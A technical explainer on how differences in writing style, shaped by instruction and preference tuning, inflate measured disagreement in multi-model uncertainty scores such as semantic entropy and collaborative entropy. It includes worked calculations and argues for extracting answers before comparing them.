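# How differences in writing style distort measured disagreement between language models

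## How the answers of several models become an uncertainty score

Uncertainty estimation for language models gives each answer a number that reflects how likely it is to be wrong. One family of methods calculates this number by asking several models the same question and measuring how much their answers differ, on the assumption that wide disagreement indicates a doubtful answer. Model Council, a consumer product that the AI search company Perplexity launched in February 2026, applies this idea. According to Thomson Reuters, it sends every query to three models (Claude, GPT and Gemini), uses a fourth to write a single reply, and treats disagreement among the three as a signal in its own right.

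Suppose someone asks two models for the capital of France. One replies "Paris". The other writes a formatted paragraph with the city's name in bold, a sentence about the Seine and an offer of further help. Most readers would say the models agree, since both replies name the same city, but a word-by-word comparison would show almost no overlap. The replies differ in style, meaning the length, layout, wording and tone of an answer, as distinct from what it asserts in reply to the question. Whether that difference adds to the measured disagreement depends on the comparison rule, the procedure for judging whether, or how far, two answers agree.

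### Uncertainty from a single model

Methods for several models grew out of methods for one. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), so a program can draw several different answers to the same question by sampling. If the answers scatter, the model has no settled answer. But they also scatter in wording, and Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a way to discount that. They sample a set of answers and put those that mean the same into one semantic cluster. They then add up the probability in each cluster and take the Shannon entropy of the result, which they call semantic entropy:

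$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is a cluster and $p(c \mid x)$ is the share of probability that falls in it. The entropy is zero when one cluster holds all the probability and greatest when all clusters hold equal shares. In an example from the same work, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers leaves shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. An entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, merges the answers.

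Many commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities. For these models, one can instead count how many sampled answers fall in each cluster. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that counting works about as well as using token probabilities.

The usual test of an uncertainty score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every wrong answer above every right one has an AUROC of 1. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy computed without clustering answers by meaning.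 Ignoring shared meaning therefore lowered the average by about 0.1, even though all the answers to a question came from the same model.

In practice, systems mostly use the score for abstention, which means declining to answer when the score is above a threshold. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version in which the system replaces a low-confidence answer with "I do not know". With a stricter threshold, the system answers fewer questions and, if the score is informative, gets a smaller share of those wrong. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it would push more answers over a fixed threshold.

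### Why one model is not enough

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, and so does a model that gives the right answer every time. *SAC3* (2023) gives an example in which a model is asked whether 3691 is prime. The model consistently answers no and gives 7 and 13 as factors, but 3691 is prime. Drawing more samples from that model only repeats the mistake, while a second model's answer exposes it.

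Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered KRAS G12D. The researchers state explicitly that the method does not help when a model consistently repeats a misconception from its training data.

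In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such repeated errors are. They drew 15 samples alongside each model's main answer to short factual questions from SciQ and TriviaQA, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. On errors that varied from sample to sample, semantic entropy reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the model and dataset. On self-consistent errors, it fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, which is close to chance or worse. Much of this drop follows from the definition, because they identified self-consistent errors with the same entailment test that semantic entropy uses. Their finding about model size does not have this problem. Among Qwen and Llama models from 2024 with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or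 rose slightly.

A second model is useful because it tends to make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same one on only 9.6%. (Llama-3.1-70B is five times the size and presumably got some of the others right, but a right answer exposes the error just as well.) Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in computer programs in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*. They drew six programs from one model for each of a set of easy coding problems and ran them to see which ones behaved identically. Among the problems with at least three wrong programs, five or six programs shared one wrong behaviour in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When they took three programs from each model instead, the figure was 6%. Any five of these six programs must include some from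 both models, so the two models seldom made the same mistake.

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) roughly estimated how well any uncertainty score based on pairwise comparisons among one model's answers could predict errors. They trained a neural network to predict errors from all of those comparisons, and the best existing scores performed almost as well as the network. Adding answers from a second model raised the estimated limit, in some cases even when the second model was weaker than the first.

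In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues considered using several models and expected this to improve results, but they thought training several large models would be too expensive. Since then, many companies have released the weights of comparable models, so anyone can query several without training any.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

When several models each answer a question multiple times, within-model variation is how much one model's answers differ from each other, and between-model disagreement is how much answers from different models differ beyond that variation. Researchers often interpret within-model variation as aleatoric uncertainty and between-model disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

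Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which has one answer if the asker means teams and another if the asker means players. Improving the model would not resolve this ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more knowledge could reduce it.

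The pairing of these concepts with the two measurements rests on an identity from information theory. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Depeweg and colleagues formalised its use for this purpose in 2018. Let $Y$ be the answer and let $\Theta$ stand for the model, which one treats as unknown. Then

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid \Theta) + I(Y;\Theta)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid \Theta)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if one knew which model was correct, which is why, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, it is considered aleatoric. The mutual information $I(Y;\Theta)$ is the amount one would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which model was correct. It is called epistemic because it measures the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is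 correct. This term is zero if every model gives the same distribution over answers and positive if the distributions differ.

The labels are less precise than the algebra because within-model variation can also be epistemic. A single model that lacks the relevant knowledge may produce a different wrong answer each time. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) concede in *CoE* that this applies to their own score. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that, in next-token prediction, the average entropy of a calibrated model's predictions (one whose probabilities match actual frequencies) includes both irreducible uncertainty and uncertainty due to information the model fails to capture.

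The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" also depend on what one varies. Walha and colleagues discuss a method by Hou and colleagues (2024) that keeps one model and varies how the question is read by generating several clarifications of it. The formula stays the same, but the mutual information now measures ambiguity in the question and counts as aleatoric, while the remaining entropy counts as epistemic.

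In the Bayesian version of the identity, $\Theta$ ranges over models that are plausible given one set of training data. But the language models that people compare in practice come from different companies, which use different data and different methods of further training. Wei and colleagues therefore call the disagreement among them a "practical proxy" for epistemic uncertainty. Any other systematic difference between the companies' models can also enter the disagreement term.

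### The score from shared clusters

CoE, short for collaborative entropy, applies this split to the meanings of answers. With equal weights for all models, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Draw several answers to the question from each of $K$ models.
2. Pool all the answers and sort them into shared semantic clusters $c_1, \dots, c_l$.
3. For each model $i$, work out $p_i$, the distribution of its answers over these clusters.
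4. Average the distributions to get $\bar p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i p_i$.

The comparison in step 2 is harder than in semantic entropy for one model, because the rule has to recognise the same answer in texts by different models.

The entropy of the average then splits in two:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

$H(p_i)$ is the semantic entropy of model $i$, so the first sum is the average within-model variation. The second sum is the between-model disagreement. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another:

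$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) = \sum_{j} p_i(c_j)\,\ln\frac{p_i(c_j)}{\bar p(c_j)}$$

The split follows from writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference of logarithms. Each KL divergence then becomes $-H(p_i) - \sum_j p_i(c_j)\ln \bar p(c_j)$. Averaging the second term over the models replaces $p_i$ with $\bar p$ and gives $H(\bar p)$, so the mean divergence is $H(\bar p)$ minus the mean of the $H(p_i)$.

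Suppose two models each answer the capital question ten times. Model 1 answers Paris every time and model 2 answers Lyon every time. Over the clusters (Paris, Lyon), $p_1 = (1, 0)$ and $p_2 = (0, 1)$, which average to $\bar p = (0.5, 0.5)$. Neither model's answers vary, so both semantic entropies are zero. Each model's divergence from the average is $1 \times \ln(1/0.5) = \ln 2 = 0.693$, so the mean divergence is also 0.693. All the uncertainty therefore comes from disagreement between the models. The table compares this case with three others.

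| Model 1 (Paris, Lyon) | Model 2 (Paris, Lyon) | Within models | Between models | Total $H(\bar p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.509 | 0.102 | 0.611 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two models that each give the cities equal probability have the same total as two certain models that contradict each other, and only the split distinguishes these cases. In the bottom row, both models are certain of Lyon, so the score is zero even though the answer is wrong. *CUSP* (2026) warns that low disagreement does not imply correctness, since all the models may favour the same wrong answer.

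The value $\ln 2$ is also the maximum disagreement between two equally weighted models on this measure. For $K$ such models the maximum is $\ln K$, which they reach when each is certain of an answer that no other model gives. The calculation takes the clusters as given, so a rule that put the bare "Paris" and the formatted paragraph in separate clusters would also produce 0.693.

*CUSP* and Wei and colleagues call the mean KL divergence from the average by its other name, the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. Wei and colleagues call the total "ensemble semantic entropy", which equals CoE when the weights are equal. Sun and colleagues present their KL term as more sensitive than the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the alternative they tested applies the Jensen–Shannon formula to each model paired with the average, which is a different calculation from the generalised divergence. Their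 definition also allows unequal weights, in which case the identity with $H(\bar p)$ no longer holds, because the weights apply to the divergences and not to the semantic entropies.

### The score from similarities

Clusters force a yes-or-no decision on every pair of answers. The other common approach gives each pair a degree of similarity, $s$, often the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the two texts). Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use it to score one model, the reference model, against a set of others:

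$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(r, r')\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(r, q)\,]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are two answers from the reference model, $q$ is an answer from one of the other models, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over samples. The gap is the average similarity within the reference model minus the average similarity across models. Hamidieh and colleagues treat the gap as epistemic uncertainty and one minus the within-model similarity as aleatoric uncertainty. Adding the two cancels the within-model similarity, so the total uncertainty is one minus the similarity across models. Xue and colleagues use a similar score, a weighted average of the mean distance within the model and the mean distance across models, and compute the similarities with an entailment model.

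When one model is certain the answer is Paris and the other is certain it is Lyon, the similarity within each model is 1. If the similarity $s$ between the two answers is 0.6, the gap is 0.4. Unlike $\ln 2$, this value has no fixed meaning because it depends on the choice of $s$.

The gap can also be negative, unlike a KL divergence. Suppose $s$ is 1 when two answers name the same city and 0 otherwise, and the reference model answers Paris 90% of the time and Lyon 10% of the time. Two of its answers match with probability $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. If the other model always answers Paris, a cross-model pair matches with probability 0.9. The gap is then $0.82 - 0.9 = -0.08$, because the reference model's answers resemble the other model's answers more than they resemble one another.

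Both scores need models that differ. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that near-copies would produce a small gap even when all of them are wrong. They therefore chose models of similar size from different companies, citing differences in data, starting weights and "alignment protocols". This phrase covers the training that turns a base model (one trained only to predict text) into an assistant.

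That training usually has two parts. Instruction tuning further trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses. The model then tends to answer a question, whereas a base model might continue with a list of similar questions. Preference tuning further trains the model towards responses that people choose, or that a reward model predicts they would choose. Its best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for responses that score well, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Sun and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct, and each company did its own tuning.

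## How tuning gives each model its own length, format and wording

Tuning affects the style of a model's answers as well as their content. People tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, and reward models trained on people's choices learn this preference. Optimisation can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Because developers start from different base models and use different data, reward models and corrections, their models end up with different habits.

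### Length and format in people's votes

Much of the evidence on people's taste in style comes from public rankings of chat models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chat model a strength $u$ and sets the probability that model A beats model B at $\sigma(u_A - u_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A model can raise its score by giving better answers or by presenting equally good ones more attractively.

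In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, published a ranking that adjusts for style. It takes account of an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists in markdown, the notation that chat models use for formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which adds the style differences between the two answers to the regression:

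$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(u_A - u_B + w \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ lists the differences and $w$ gives their weights. The strengths then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. The method divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

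Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, gives a weight of 0.238 for length, against 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. In the same analysis, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and emoji made almost no difference.

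Users also favored longer answers in a second ranking. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. (The two figures need not add up to 100%, because users could also call a tie.) Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth. OpenAI's o3 often used no markdown when Scale AI queried it through the API, and adjusting for markdown raised it from ninth place to fifth.

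These weights may overstate how much people like length for its own sake, because the votes are observational and a longer answer may also be a better one. Li and colleagues mention step-by-step explanations, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

Arena was still publishing a style-adjusted text ranking in 2026. In *Text style control is out of sync* (andreferretti), a user pointed out that the dataset lacked Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from May of that year, and a maintainer added it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site left its search ranking unadjusted in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena began correcting some votes for two further biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company that had supplied the earlier turns of the conversation. The log covers models up to October 2026 but gives no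 lengths or formatting counts for them, so it doesn't show whether their styles have converged. Outsiders could investigate this to some extent because the ranking code and a fraction of the data are public, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

A reward model is trained on the same kind of comparison. It gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the scores so that $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$ matches how often people choose $y_1$ over $y_2$. This procedure doesn't use people's reasons for their choices. If the chosen answers contain more bold text, scoring bold text higher helps fit the data.

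*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests a standard reward model trained on preference data that deliberately favours certain formats. The model favoured answers with bold text 89.0% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Filtering out the biased examples reduced the bias but also lowered the model's score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several such biases by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text.

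The next stage of RLHF trains the language model to get high scores without moving too far from its starting point. If $\pi$ is the model's distribution over answers and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution it starts from, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away. The best possible solution has a simple form:

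$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $\beta$ can amplify a slight preference. Suppose two answers assert the same thing, the starting model gives them equal probability, and the longer one scores 0.1 higher. That difference corresponds to people choosing the longer answer 52.5% of the time. After optimisation, the longer answer is $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as likely as the shorter. When the model gives one of these two answers, it gives the longer one 55% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, 73% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 88% with $\beta = 0.05$. Two developers with the same reward model could therefore get noticeably different styles by choosing different values of $\beta$.

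DPO is designed to reach the same solution and can have the same effect. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, on people's choices between an assistant's answers in conversations. The preferred answers were about 5% longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens compared with 75.7. After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Summaries of Reddit posts lengthened similarly, and answers were longer at smaller values of $\beta$.

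The way DPO scores an answer may partly explain this. Its implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. Because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, this logarithm is a sum with one term per token, so longer answers have more terms. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the implicit reward and the length of the training answers, and a modified version of DPO that weakens this link gave answers 10–40% shorter.

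Park and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. With the penalty, answers were only slightly longer than before DPO. Some runs with the penalty matched the length of runs with a larger $\beta$ and won nearly 20% more often on the conversations, as judged by GPT-4. Much of the extra length was therefore unnecessary. Each developer also chooses its own value of $\alpha$.

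### Biases that remain after correction

Developers have curated the training data for newer reward models to remove the preference for length, and some of these models are now biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordier version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words in the shorter version and 477 in the wordier one. A reward model without length bias would choose each version over the wrong answer equally often. An older model, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models chose it less often when it was wordy, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

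All five also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the rate at which they chose it by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour or disfavour the writing of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they calculated how probable 4,800 answers were under that model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this relative probability with the reward. An answer that is unusually probable under a Qwen model, for example, resembles Qwen's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. By their estimate, these stronger correlations account for 4–16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. Removing a single direction from a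 reward model's internal representation reduced its biases towards length and certainty, but they doubt this would work for the preference for or against particular models' writing, because that signal is entangled with content. They did not train language models on these rewards, so any effect on those models' styles is an inference.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 0.56 to 0.41. Training with the same reward model and no penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes even though it targeted only length.

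A correction can also look successful on average and fail on individual questions. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to the five reward models from the earlier study. Across all answers to a set of general instructions, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same instruction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. The bias within a question matters more for measured disagreement, because uncertainty scores compare answers to the same question.

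Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that a method had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. They also proved that the same correction to the same reward model can succeed, shift the bias or lower quality, depending on the language model being trained. Developers who use the same reward model and correction can therefore still end up with models that write differently.

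### Identifying a model from its answers

If tuning gives each model recognisable habits, a program should be able to tell which model wrote an answer. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* with three groups of models. The first group was five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The second was the instruction-tuned versions of four smaller models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The third was the base versions of those four. All the models in a group responded to the same prompts. The researchers collected 11,000 texts from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest.

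The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of texts from the chat models, 96.3% from the instruction-tuned models and 87.3% from the base models. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for the chat models and 25% for the other two groups. The method also worked on new kinds of prompt. For the instruction-tuned models, classifiers trained on one of four collections of prompts were at least 88% accurate on each of the others.

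Length and layout explain only part of this. Accuracy was still 93.0% when the researchers asked the instruction-tuned models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text without markdown. They also trained a new classifier on each of several altered versions of the texts, with the following results.

| Text given to the classifier | Chat models | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
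|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Markdown and punctuation removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same, with words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same, with letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Markdown only, all words masked | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
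| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Tuned models can be identified in large part by their word choice, since identification accuracy stays near 89% even when the words are in random order. GPT-4o often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude often used "according to" and "based on". The first token alone was enough to identify the model about half the time. Markdown also helps identify tuned models, even with every word masked. Claude, for instance, wrote many answers with no bold text or headers. Markdown does little to identify base models, probably because they mostly write plain text.

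Sun, Yin and colleagues also measured how similar the chat models' answers to the same prompt were. On ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in individual words, pairs of answers from the same model averaged 0.660 and pairs from different models averaged 0.499. The averages were 0.414 and 0.256 on ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account, and 0.482 and 0.220 on BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words. Hamidieh and colleagues interpret the gap between same-model and cross-model similarity as epistemic uncertainty, and on BERTScore that gap is 0.262. But most of the prompts were open-ended requests with more than one acceptable answer, so the gap combines differences in style with differences in content, and the researchers did not separate them.

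The paraphrased and translated texts raise the same difficulty. When a user asked for alternatives to Brie in a recipe, GPT-4o listed Camembert, Taleggio, Fontina, goat cheese and Havarti. A model that usually recommended feta instead would be recognisable in any language. High accuracy after translation could therefore come from content, from habits of organisation that remain after rewriting, or from both. Sun, Yin and colleagues conclude that meaning contributes to the differences.

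Accuracy also measures how reliably the models differ, not how much. A model that opened every answer with "Certainly!" would be easy to identify, but that one word would barely change the similarity between two long answers. An accuracy of 97.1% therefore does not show how much style would raise a particular uncertainty score.

When Llama 3.1 8B generated answers with different sampling methods, a classifier could tell two methods apart at most 59.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. A model's style evidently changes little from one sample to the next. If a comparison rule is sensitive to style, it will therefore mainly affect measured disagreement between models, and affect measured variation within a model much less. Drawing more samples from each model would not average out this effect.

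Four sizes of Qwen2.5 were much harder to tell apart than models from different companies. They were identified correctly 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Choosing models from different companies, as Hamidieh and colleagues did, therefore probably increases the differences in style.

### Separating the stages of tuning

Sun, Yin and colleagues' classifier was 96.3% accurate for the instruction-tuned models and 87.3% accurate for their base versions, but tuning may not account for the whole difference because the two groups were tested differently. The tuned models answered requests from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, while the base models continued passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and the sampling settings also differed. The lower figure for base models seems to come largely from one pair, Llama and Qwen, which the classifier could tell apart only 81.7%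 of the time. It was at least 95.7% accurate for every other pair of base models. Base models therefore already differ considerably, and tuning replaces or adds to those differences.

Two further experiments in the same study provide better evidence on instruction tuning. In the first, the researchers trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT-written dialogues. Accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. In the second, they trained two copies of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on answers to the same requests, one using answers from the tuned Llama and the other using answers from the tuned Gemma. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The training answers had a much larger effect than the base model. However, those answers differed in content as well as style, and at least some of their traits may have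 come from preference tuning, which Meta had applied to its Llama model.

Training on another model's answers may also make models from different companies more alike. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier without any examples from Grok and then ran it on Grok's answers. It attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. This does not prove that xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's output, since the two could resemble each other for other reasons.

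The clearest evidence about preference tuning concerns length. Park and colleagues compared a model before and after DPO, so the increase in length came from that stage alone. Lamparth and colleagues changed only the length penalty between their runs, which isolates its effect. Both experiments used models of about 3 billion parameters, and neither tested whether a classifier could tell the results apart. It remains unknown how much of the difference between today's commercial models comes from instruction tuning and how much from preference tuning.

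There is less evidence on system prompts, the standing instructions that a company or developer places before the user's message. The requests for short or plain answers are only indirect evidence, because the researchers added them to the user's prompt. They show that an instruction can greatly change the length and layout of a model's answers while leaving the model recognisable, and that it can also change their content. When asked for plain text, GPT-4o replaced its list of five alternatives to Brie with a short paragraph that named two, Camembert and triple cream cheese, the second of which had not been on the list.

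## The case for extracting the answer before comparing

Answer extraction reduces each response to a short standard form, such as "paris" or "72", before comparing them. The basic argument for it is that when a question is factual, only differences in the facts should count as disagreement. Another is that without extraction, a model's consistent style is likely to add mainly to between-model disagreement, the part of the score that people interpret as a lack of knowledge.

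### Why style enters the between-model term

The classifier experiments by Sun, Yin and colleagues support this, since different models were much easier to tell apart than different sampling methods for one model. When the task was to identify which of five temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is) had been used, a classifier was right only 37.9% of the time, where chance is 20%. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites several other studies in which stable patterns of style identified a model, even after its text was paraphrased or translated.

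Information theory makes the argument more precise. Let $Y$ be the full text of a response, $A$ the answer extracted from it and $\Theta$ the model that wrote it. Since $Y$ determines $A$, the mutual information between text and model has two parts:

$$I(Y;\Theta) = I(A;\Theta) + I(Y;\Theta \mid A)$$

The first part is disagreement about the answer. The second is how much the rest of the text, including style and any extra content such as a sentence about the Seine, reveals about which model wrote it once the answer is known. Extraction keeps only the first part. Within-model variation splits in the same way, into $H(A \mid \Theta)$ and $H(Y \mid A, \Theta)$. If every model had one fixed wording for each answer, $H(Y \mid A, \Theta)$ would be zero and style would add only to between-model disagreement.

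For full texts, the total, $I(Y;\Theta)$, is close to its maximum, which is $\ln 5 = 1.61$ for five equally common models. Fano's inequality turns a classifier's accuracy into a lower bound on mutual information, and the classifier's 97.1% accuracy on the five chat models gives a bound of 1.44. A score that treated every distinct text as a different answer would therefore be near its maximum on the average request and could do little to show which answers really conflict. Some of the 1.44 reflects content, because most of the requests were open-ended.

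Practical comparison rules ignore much of the wording, so only some differences in style affect their results. Suppose two models always answer "Paris", one in a single word and the other in a formatted paragraph. A rule that always treats the two forms as different gives a score of 0.693, all of it between models, which is the same as if one model had answered "Paris" and the other "Lyon". Extracting the answer before comparing reduces the score to 0.

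The rule may also split off only some of the longer answers. If it splits off 60% of them, the second model's distribution over the two clusters is (0.4, 0.6), which has an entropy of 0.673. The first model's entropy is zero, so the mean within-model variation is 0.337. The average of the two distributions is (0.7, 0.3), which has an entropy of 0.611, leaving 0.274 for between-model disagreement. The table shows how the error divides between within-model variation and between-model disagreement for other shares.

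| Share of the second model's answers split off | Within models | Between models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.325 |
| 60% | 0.337 | 0.274 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.163 | 0.526 | 0.688 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

In this example, style adds mainly to between-model disagreement only if the rule splits off more than two-thirds of the second model's answers. At two-thirds, the average distribution (2/3, 1/3) has the same entropy as the second model's distribution (1/3, 2/3), so the between-model and within-model terms are equal. Below that, most of the error appears as within-model variation, even though the second model always gives the same answer. So even when a model's style is steady, the error stays in one term only if the rule treats that style consistently.

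Style also distorts low scores more than high ones. When two models are certain of the same answer, style can raise their measured disagreement from zero to the maximum. Two models that are certain of different answers already have the maximum score, so style can't raise it. If each model is certain of its answer to every question and the rule always separates their styles, every question gets the maximum score of 0.693, and the AUROC is 0.5.

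### The untested proposal in Collaborative Entropy

Sun, Wu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their March 2026 paper on CoE, writing that the between-model term may capture superficial differences, such as verbosity or formatting preferences that come from different RLHF procedures. They suggest extracting a standard answer from each response before clustering, but leave this to future work, so their published results include any error that style causes.

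They tested CoE on 200 questions each from TriviaQA and SQuAD, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, plus an entailment model for the clustering. The AUROCs on TriviaQA were as follows.

| Score | Llama and Qwen | Llama, Qwen and Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| CoE | 0.683 | 0.772 |
| Between-model term alone | 0.661 | 0.716 |
| Within-model term alone | 0.666 | 0.673 |
| Mean semantic entropy | 0.670 | 0.687 |

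On SQuAD, CoE reached 0.878 with the three models and 0.811 with two copies of each.

The differences on TriviaQA are small for a sample of this size. Hanley and McNeil's formula estimates the standard error of an AUROC $a$ from the numbers of wrong answers $m$ and right answers $n$:

$$SE^2 = \frac{a(1-a) + (m-1)(Q_1 - a^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - a^2)}{mn}$$

Here $Q_1 = a/(2-a)$ and $Q_2 = 2a^2/(1+a)$. With two models, 115 of the 200 answers (57.5%) were right, so the standard error is 0.039 and the 95% interval is about 0.61 to 0.76. With three models, 37.5% were right, the standard error is 0.033, and the 95% interval is about 0.71 to 0.84.

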